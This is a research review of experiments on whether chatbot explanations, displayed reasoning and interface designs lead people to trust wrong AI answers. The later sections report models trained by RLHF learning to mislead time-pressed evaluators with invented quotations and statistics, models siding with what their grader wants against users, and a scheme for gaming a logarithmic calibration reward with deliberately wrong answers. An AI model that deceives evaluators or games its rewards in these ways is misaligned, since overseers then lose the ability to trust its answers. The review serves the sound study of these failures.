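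The kind of explanation students saw may account for much of this. The prompt asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options and how it related to the argument, and Cohen and colleagues showed students the unedited text. This text was closer to a two-sided explanation than to a defence of one answer, so a student who doubted GPT-5's choice already had some reasoning about the alternatives.

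The gap between 16.2 and 47.5 per cent can't be attributed simply to the difference between pictures and words, because the experiments differed in other ways. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and then guesses has a one in seven chance of being right on the visual puzzles and a one in three chance on the LSAT. The students were also different, and GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had so much trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes put the counts in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

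### The cost of checking

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. On this view, even an unfaithful explanation can be good. They also think that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the many experiments in which explanations didn't help.

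Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that people choose whether to check. In simplified form, someone checks an answer when

(P(right if they check) − P(right if they don't)) × value of being right > cost of checking

In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A path drawn through the maze is easy to check, because the reader can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Such explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake.

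The gain from checking can't be larger than the model's error rate. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, perfect checking adds 40 percentage points to the user's accuracy, but if it is right 95 per cent of the time, perfect checking adds only five. People may therefore sensibly check better models less, and the errors that remain will be harder to catch. An explanation may make checking easier, but if it makes the answer look nearly certain, checking will also seem less worthwhile.

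The account fits the LSAT result because the question contains the whole argument, so readers can compare the explanation with it. It also fits the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which readers couldn't tell from a paragraph whether its facts were true. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent.

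The account is easy to apply after the fact, though. A sentence such as "each row has one more triangle" also takes little effort to check, since the triangles are on the screen, yet the explanations of the visual puzzles didn't help. Turning words into shapes may take effort, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure it. The maze experiments are better support because the researchers themselves varied how much effort checking took. To test the account on other tasks, someone would need to measure how long checking takes before finding out whether the explanations work.

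### Checking a claim about a scene

Explanations of physical situations mix general claims with claims about the particular case. Suppose a chatbot says that a shelf will hold heavy books because its brackets are screwed into the studs behind the plasterboard. Most readers can judge the general claim that studs hold more weight than plasterboard. But the explanation doesn't help them check whether these brackets are screwed into studs, and it would read the same if the chatbot had guessed.

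The ice puzzle is easier in this respect because the question describes everything that matters about the glass. A reader needs only to know, or find out, that ice shrinks as it melts. An explanation makes the claims in it easier to check, but the wrong explanation leaves out the shrinking. Similarly, someone who checks each reason given for walking to the car wash may end up more confident in the bad advice.

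People can catch the mistake in the advice to walk by imagining that they arrive at the car wash on foot. This takes a couple of seconds, so effort can't be what stops them. More likely it doesn't occur to them, which is a weakness of any theory in which people weigh up whether to check. An explanation that said "assuming that the car is already there" would be much easier to reject, even though it would be no better an argument for walking.

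Explanations don't always help, even when people can see the image being explained. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier that was right on ten of them. Some saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs, or a paragraph in which GPT-4V justified the prediction. The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

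| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

This design isolates the effect of the explanation, since the predictions came from the same classifier in every group. Compared with the prediction alone, adding the explanatory paragraph made people accept right predictions about 5 points more often and wrong ones about 6.5 points more often. Their overall accuracy still improved because the classifier was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, the paragraphs would lower people's accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

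The paragraphs rarely contained anything invented, but Xu and colleagues found that they often included features that were only partly present or hard to see. One paragraph about a harmless mole included the claim that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone can see from the photograph that this is roughly true, but they also need to know how lopsided a harmless mole can be. Similarly, a reader could see the bracket in a photograph of a shelf without knowing how thick it should be.

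### Doctors

If knowledge makes checking easier, experts should benefit more from explanations. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who named the skin condition in each photograph. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and the prediction with a paragraph raised it by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance.

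Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted them. But the doctors' accuracy was already low, so it could not have dropped much. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the classifier's different wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. The people judging moles started at about 70 per cent accuracy, so theirs could drop much more.

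Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. One of their measures counts people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. That also describes people who couldn't have diagnosed the cases the AI got wrong, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill.

There is better evidence that the paragraphs helped doctors judge how confident to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with a prediction and a paragraph, and the benefit held when the classifier was wrong. For the general public, wrong predictions with paragraphs made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. So the same kind of text seems to have helped doctors notice their own uncertainty but misled people without medical training.

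A study of radiologists looks more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments, or a step-by-step explanation. Those who saw the step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 14.2).

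This comparison doesn't isolate the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it explained step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a short answer. One more right answer in 20 cases could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. The short answers also averaged 63 words and could include a few reasons, so the experiment mostly compares short text with long text. (In the printed example, the step-by-step text gives the diagnosis first, which makes it a post-hoc explanation.)

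The advantage remained after statistically controlling for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were uniformly right or wrong across the groups, but they note that this excludes the cases where GPT-4's help mattered more.

Spitzer and colleagues say that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot bad advice, but their figures don't support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the short answer. The largest difference was in cases where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, where radiologists followed 94.0 per cent of diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2 per cent with the short answer.

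The lists of five diagnoses did worst. Radiologists followed GPT-4's first choice 80 per cent of the time when it and its explanation were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people forget about diagnoses that aren't on it. GPT-4 was wrong on more cases in this format, so part of the difference may come from the cases rather than the format.

### Judging proposals

Expertise should help less when nobody can check the answer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons. As in the mole experiment, comparing the two groups that saw recommendations can isolate the effect of the reasons.

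Across 3,002 decisions, written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow a recommendation but didn't improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), found that on subjective criteria evaluators followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. This was true of both experts and non-experts. The verifiability account would predict this, because even an expert can't use a written explanation to check whether a young project will succeed.

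The study has attracted attention mainly for finding that written reasons made evaluators reject more good proposals. The 2025 abstract says only that the reasons "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions", but a later version seems to go further. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, recommendations without reasons brought decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, and adding reasons removed that improvement. In the 2025 abstract, evaluators did better with both kinds of AI help than they did alone.

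"Good" here means that the panel of four experts would have let the proposal through; the study did not track which projects succeeded. Okoone also reports that the reasons led evaluators to let through fewer of the proposals that the panel would have rejected. The reasons may have made evaluators stricter without making them worse at telling good proposals from bad. That strictness would still hurt an investor who needs to find the one unusual idea that pays off.

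### Questions in everyday chats

Outside experiments, chatbots often refer to evidence without giving readers an easy way to check it. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9 per cent of answers with a checkable claim appeared to mention research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a reviewer agreed with the automatic label only about two-thirds of the time. The records may also lack links that users saw on screen, but the gap is still very large.

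The doubts users expressed were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 70 per cent of answers or more, compared with about 29 per cent overall. Conversations like these were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing. One plausible reason is that users can see at once when code doesn't run, while a weak paragraph is harder to spot. This would fit the account based on the effort of checking, although Biswas and Lin didn't test it.

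They did examine which features of an answer were associated with readers questioning it. They separated checking, such as asking for a source, from challenging, such as offering a correction. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10 per cent higher, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4 per cent higher. Answers with links were also followed by more of both. It is hard to know why, because a link gives readers something to compare with the answer, but chatbots may also add links when a question is contentious.

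Visible reasoning had no consistent relationship with doubt. In one collection, made up of conversations that people had shared publicly, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 50 per cent higher when the record included a reasoning trace. In the other, made up of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to be recorded, the ratio was 14 per cent lower with a trace. The collections differ in their models and users, and people may be especially keen to share a conversation in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake. The records also don't show whether anyone read the trace.

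Overall, the features of an answer poorly predicted what the user did next, with an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing. The conversation's topic, its purpose and how far it had gone were slightly better predictors, with an AUC of 0.592. Biswas and Lin didn't determine which answers were correct, so we can't tell from their data whether people were questioning the incorrect ones.

Users may accept a chatbot's errors even after questioning it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. Some of the participants who relied on the chatbot most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the error. Those questions would look like checking in a chat log. The participants who relied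 on it least read the task carefully and edited what they pasted, but the log would show almost none of this.

It is also unclear what can be inferred about users' beliefs from their questions. In these records, checking an answer means asking the chatbot itself. Someone who reads that the glass will overflow and replies "Are you sure?" doubts that answer, but presumably expects the chatbot to be able to think again about floating ice. A user who regards the chatbot as autocomplete might see no point in asking, so the log would not show their doubt.

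## Which interface choices reduce misplaced trust?

Several interface choices make people accept fewer wrong answers from a model, but most of them also make people reject some right ones. Nearly all the experiments measure whether people accept answers. Some also include questions about trust, but none includes a direct question about whether people think the model understands its subject.

### Arguing both sides

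Readers who see one good argument may not think of a counterargument, so a chatbot could supply one. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) by asking 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, and half were false. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it.

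The study had five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claims. Of the groups that also saw other material, one saw passages from Wikipedia, one saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons, one saw two paragraphs arguing for and against the claim, and one saw the passages together with ChatGPT's verdict and reasons. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, including for groups that never saw it.

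| | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people got 74 per cent of claims right with one-sided explanations and 73 per cent with passages, compared with 59 per cent with the claim alone. They spent about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But anyone who had copied ChatGPT's verdicts would have got 78 per cent right.

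Two-sided explanations greatly reduced overreliance, but they also made people less accurate when the model was right, and they did not do significantly better than the passages in either column of the table. If the rates in the table held for other models, two-sided explanations would be better than one-sided ones only for a model that was right less than 60 per cent of the time. With a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations would lower people's accuracy from about 84 to 72 per cent.

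Two-sided explanations also don't seem to have helped people tell ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones. If siding with its verdict counts as acceptance, d′, which measures this ability, is 0.74 with one-sided explanations and 0.76 with two-sided ones. People who saw both arguments may have sided with ChatGPT less often partly because they never saw its verdict. Palod and colleagues kept the answer on screen, and people still accepted both right and wrong answers less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

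ChatGPT's bad arguments gave readers some help in judging the claims. For example, it argued against the claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that Neptune has 14 known moons. Sometimes it ignored the instruction to argue both sides and argued for the same verdict twice, and readers then usually adopted that verdict. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so its two-sided explanations could be harder to judge.

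Two-sided explanations might work better for the car wash question than for trivia. A poor case for driving might say only that driving is faster, but a good one would mention that the car has to be at the car wash, which would be enough for most readers to decide.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. An interface can delay showing its answer, so that people can't simply adopt it right away.

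In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of presenting AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

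When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion agreed with it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, people agreed 48 per cent of the time and were right 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI help were right 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm.

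Overall accuracy was almost the same with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as without them (56 per cent). Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right.

The three forcing designs had similar effects, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. People found these designs more complex to use than immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort get both the ingredient and its replacement right more often, but others showed no clear improvement on this measure.

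Tan and colleagues found that people rated slower replies as more thoughtful, so a pause that gives readers time to think could also lead them to believe that the model was thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy mental effort. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes forcing designs meant to help people catch invented content in language models' answers, such as making them read the material first, highlight parts of it or form their own view. It warns that forcing can make automation bias worse.

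### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Having people answer a question before they see a language model's advice doesn't prevent overreliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated the contents of two jars, each time before seeing advice from GPT-4o. The LSAT advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. When it was wrong and differed from their own answer, people who saw it unaltered switched to it 56 per cent of the time. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the advice before answering.

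The table compares three changes to the advice. One added a warning to verify the information and adapt it to the person's problem, because the model might not know their full context. Another highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. The third left out the answer, so people had to work out which option the argument supported. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and its d′ scores are calculated from the paper's switching rates.

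| LSAT advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The plain warning did best, which is surprising because it was the same for right and wrong advice and didn't indicate which to reject. It may have prompted people to use what they already knew. But the evidence is weak. The improvement came from two questions and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and final accuracy didn't detectably differ between the groups. The warning also didn't clearly improve discrimination when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a permanent warning.

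Highlighting lowered acceptance of correct advice nearly as much as it lowered acceptance of wrong advice, though the drop for correct advice could be due to chance. People also took longer to use the highlighted advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than unaltered advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones.

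Highlighting improbable words can mark text that isn't wrong, because a low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways. It also misses confident mistakes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one model assigned "walk" about a million times the probability of "drive", so the highlighting would leave the mistaken "walk" unmarked.

Leaving out the answer is a stronger form of forcing. Its drawbacks were clearest in the jar task, where people had to finish a calculation to get GPT-4o's estimate. The share who moved their own estimate at all towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91 to 67 per cent. The ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first estimate was nearly twice as high as for people who saw the unaltered version.

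### Expressing doubt

A chatbot's answers can also include wording that expresses doubt. In *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models’ Uncertainty Expression*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right half the time. Half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt for one of these groups, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and with impersonal doubt for another, such as "It's not clear, but". The last column of the table shows people's willingness to use the system.

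| | Agreed with the AI | Own accuracy | Willingness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | | 74.2% | |

First-person doubt lowered agreement and willingness and raised accuracy. The differences between the impersonal-doubt and no-doubt groups were smaller and could be due to chance. The three groups with AI took about the same time per question on average, but people who saw impersonal doubt spent longer on the doubtful answers (2.2 minutes) than on the others (1.8 minutes). Since half of the AI's answers were right, the averages imply that first-person doubt lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. These figures are rough because the averages come from a statistical model,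 but the paper also attributes the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, based on an exploratory analysis.

The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the wording gave no clue to which were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate when an answer expressed no doubt (73.6 per cent) as when it did (75.7 per cent). Seeing doubt in some answers may therefore have made them more careful with all the answers. Several participants said that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to open its links or search for themselves, but such checking would help much less with a question they couldn't look up.

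When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less willing to use it, but they rated it almost as trustworthy (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without doubt). So an interface can make people act more cautiously without much changing what they think of the model.

How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those introduced by "I am certain it's". The medical answers probably kept more of their influence because they came with supporting text and links.

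Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends that designers have models express doubt in the first person, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that doubt should be most useful when it appears mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong. If every answer begins with "I'm not sure", people may learn to skip the phrase.

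### Linking claims to evidence

Links to sources make an answer easier to check. In the trivia experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers even though most people never clicked on one. An interface can go further and show which parts of an answer the sources support.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface for scientific papers that splits a model's answer and the papers into separate claims. It marks claims in the answer that have no support and claims in the papers that the answer omits. In their test, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about missions to Mars, each doing one task with PaperTrail and another with ordinary source citations.

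| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell with PaperTrail, but reliance and confidence didn't detectably change. People kept about as much of the AI's text as before, so measuring only trust would have given the false impression that they had become more cautious in practice. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that, in a task meant to take about 20 minutes, learning the interface took effort that people might otherwise have spent on editing. They also suggest that people may have trusted the system as a whole more because it was open about the model's faults.

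The reliance score has its own weakness. It is calculated as

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer text)

after the removal of common words such as "the". Someone who checked every sentence and found nothing wrong would score 1, the same as someone who never read the draft. The score doesn't distinguish between correct and incorrect text either, so PaperTrail could have helped people fix the right sentences without changing how much they edited. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, since it may have been too low already.

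Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, measured only trust, and their results look much better. They asked 21 crowdworkers which of two answers they trusted more, with one answer designed to be better. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 after seeing notes about sources, support for each claim, or missing topics. But the notes on the worse answers were quite blunt (for example, that the answer had "no traceable origin"). The experiment shows that people respond to accurate criticism of an answer, but a real interface would have to find the faults first.

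With everyday questions, the hard part is finding the fault. PaperTrail can detect an omission because the missing claim is in one of the papers, but nobody is likely to cite a paper stating that a car must be present to be washed. The facts in the usual argument for walking to the car wash would all pass a source check, and links to supporting sources might make the advice more convincing.

### Changing what readers see of the "thinking"

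Chatbot companies already differ in how much reasoning they show, from DeepSeek's full traces to the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer.

The experiment by Palod and colleagues compares these options most directly. People who did not see the trace accepted fewer right answers than people who saw it, but did not reject more wrong ones. People who saw a summary fell between the two groups in how often they accepted right answers. The groups were too small to be sure of these results.

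Renaming the text is an easier change, and it would partly meet the objection from Kambhampati's group that "thinking" is the wrong word for it. None of these experiments changed only the label. The closest, by Cox and colleagues, varied the contents of the "thinking" panel but kept its name. A simple test would show everyone the same summary, labeled "Thinking" for half of them and "Generated notes" for the rest, and ask them to estimate how many related puzzles the model could solve.

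Ibrahim and colleagues suggest cutting back on typing indicators and word-by-word text, which can make a chatbot seem human. This would probably lower people's opinion of the chatbot's answers, since visitors to compar:IA preferred a text much less often when it appeared all at once. But there is no reason to expect a bigger drop for wrong answers than for right ones.

Interfaces can also let people change the steps. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which users were better at checking and steering the results when the work was split into goals and assumptions they could edit. This seems more promising than hiding the text, because users who can edit an assumption can also recognise that it is false. However, few people would open an editor for a one-line question, such as one about a car wash.

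### Listing what has to be true

A simpler design would state the important assumption in the answer itself. Advice to walk could include the line "This works if you don't need the car when you get there," and nearly everyone would see the problem. The wrong answer about the ice could include "This assumes that ice takes up the same space after it melts." A reader might not know whether that is true, but would at least know what to look up.

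None of these experiments tested such a list. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 214 participants were given five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list GPT-4o had written or in their own words. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

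People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, without reporting more mental effort. They accepted significantly fewer than people who considered what might go wrong, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither exercise. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

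A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that looking for assumptions has the opposite effect, more than halving the odds of judging a plan correctly compared with doing neither exercise. This may be a coding mistake, because the adjusted results exactly reverse the original order of the four groups and make flawed plans easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw scores show the opposite. If the analysis predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, it would be good evidence in favour of looking for assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues would need to check this before anyone relies on either reading.

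Even if the exercise works, a model that fails to account for the car in its answer may also leave it off the list of conditions. Having the model write the list before it answers might help, since Jo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually got the question right when it had to describe the task first. But Li and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it more likely to apply requirements that weren't there. Readers could then reject good advice because of a condition that doesn't matter.

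A fair test would include errands where walking is fine. Some people would see advice to walk to the car wash to get the car cleaned, and others would see advice to walk there to buy a gift card. The advice would come with no list, a list written by the model, or a list written by a person. If the person's list helped and the model's didn't, the format would be sound, but the model couldn't yet write a useful list. If either list made people reject the walk to buy a gift card as often as the walk to get the car cleaned, that list would only have made them more suspicious.

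## Which training choices make rationales more or less misleading?

Training a model to win approval from hurried readers can make its wrong answers more convincing. Several other training methods might counteract this, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from tests on other models rather than people. The main exception is training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, which also made them easier for people to check.

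### Training on approval

Developers commonly adjust chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the second model. This involves three different rewards:

- R\* is whether the answer is right.
- R(human) is whether a person with limited time approves of it.
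- R(train) is the second model's prediction of that approval.

Training a chatbot to earn more approval improves its answers only to the extent that approval tracks correctness. For example, a chatbot that is unsure whether floating ice raises the water level as it melts could earn more approval by learning about displacement, or by writing a tidier argument for whatever it guessed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. The first model's reward was based on people's ratings of either similar arguments or chatbot responses in general. The second was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before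 and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Total approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three rows, while the models' accuracy barely improved. If accuracy had not changed, these figures would mean that almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. This is worse than the usual effect of adding an explanation, which makes people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

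Before training, the passage model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through an argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. It supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

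Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to make wrong answers more misleading.

The time limit probably matters a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people much longer than three minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. By contrast, someone judging the ice puzzle can see the whole question.

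The models are also old and small, at about 7 billion parameters. Newer reasoning models are trained largely by automatically checking whether their answers are right, which should reward persuasion less. But everyday advice, such as whether to walk to the car wash, can seldom be checked automatically. Newer evidence also suggests that models learn to please whoever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted, against the wishes of users or developers. The experiment doesn't show whether the later versions also wrote more convincing wrong answers.

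Raters can reward agreement as well as polish. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A user who already expects the glass to overflow may therefore rate the wrong explanation higher than the right one.

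### Automated raters

Replacing human raters with models doesn't remove the problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They varied the explanation given with each answer but kept the answer the same.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
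|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Many of the experiments on people found the same pattern. Adding persuasion techniques to a plain justification had no further effect. Generic text with no specific reasons made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation alone wasn't enough to make them more accepting.

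Knowing the answer protected the judges only partly. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93.2 per cent correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 per cent. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main test when they saw explanations, but on a different set of images Luna showed the usual pattern of rejecting fewer.

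Cai and colleagues' figures suggest what training a model on these verdicts would reward, though they didn't train one. Adding a plain justification to a wrong answer made the average judge 12.7 percentage points more likely to accept it. Without explanations, right answers were 19 points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. A model could therefore gain about two-thirds as much by explaining a wrong answer as by getting it right. The comparison is rough because the right and wrong answers were to different questions.

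On average, the judges were better at rejecting wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first. The benefit varied, and the instruction to be conservative made one judge slightly worse.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A simple reward for correctness encourages guessing, because a wild guess that happens to be right earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and penalised it when the confidence was misplaced. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

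reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and −0.04 at 20 per cent.

It might seem that a model could do well by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence. But if an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

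p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, however, the model can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Such an answer earns 0 if given with zero confidence, while an honest answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right, after grouping answers by confidence.

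| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Questions like those in training, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other sets of questions, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets of questions, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 |

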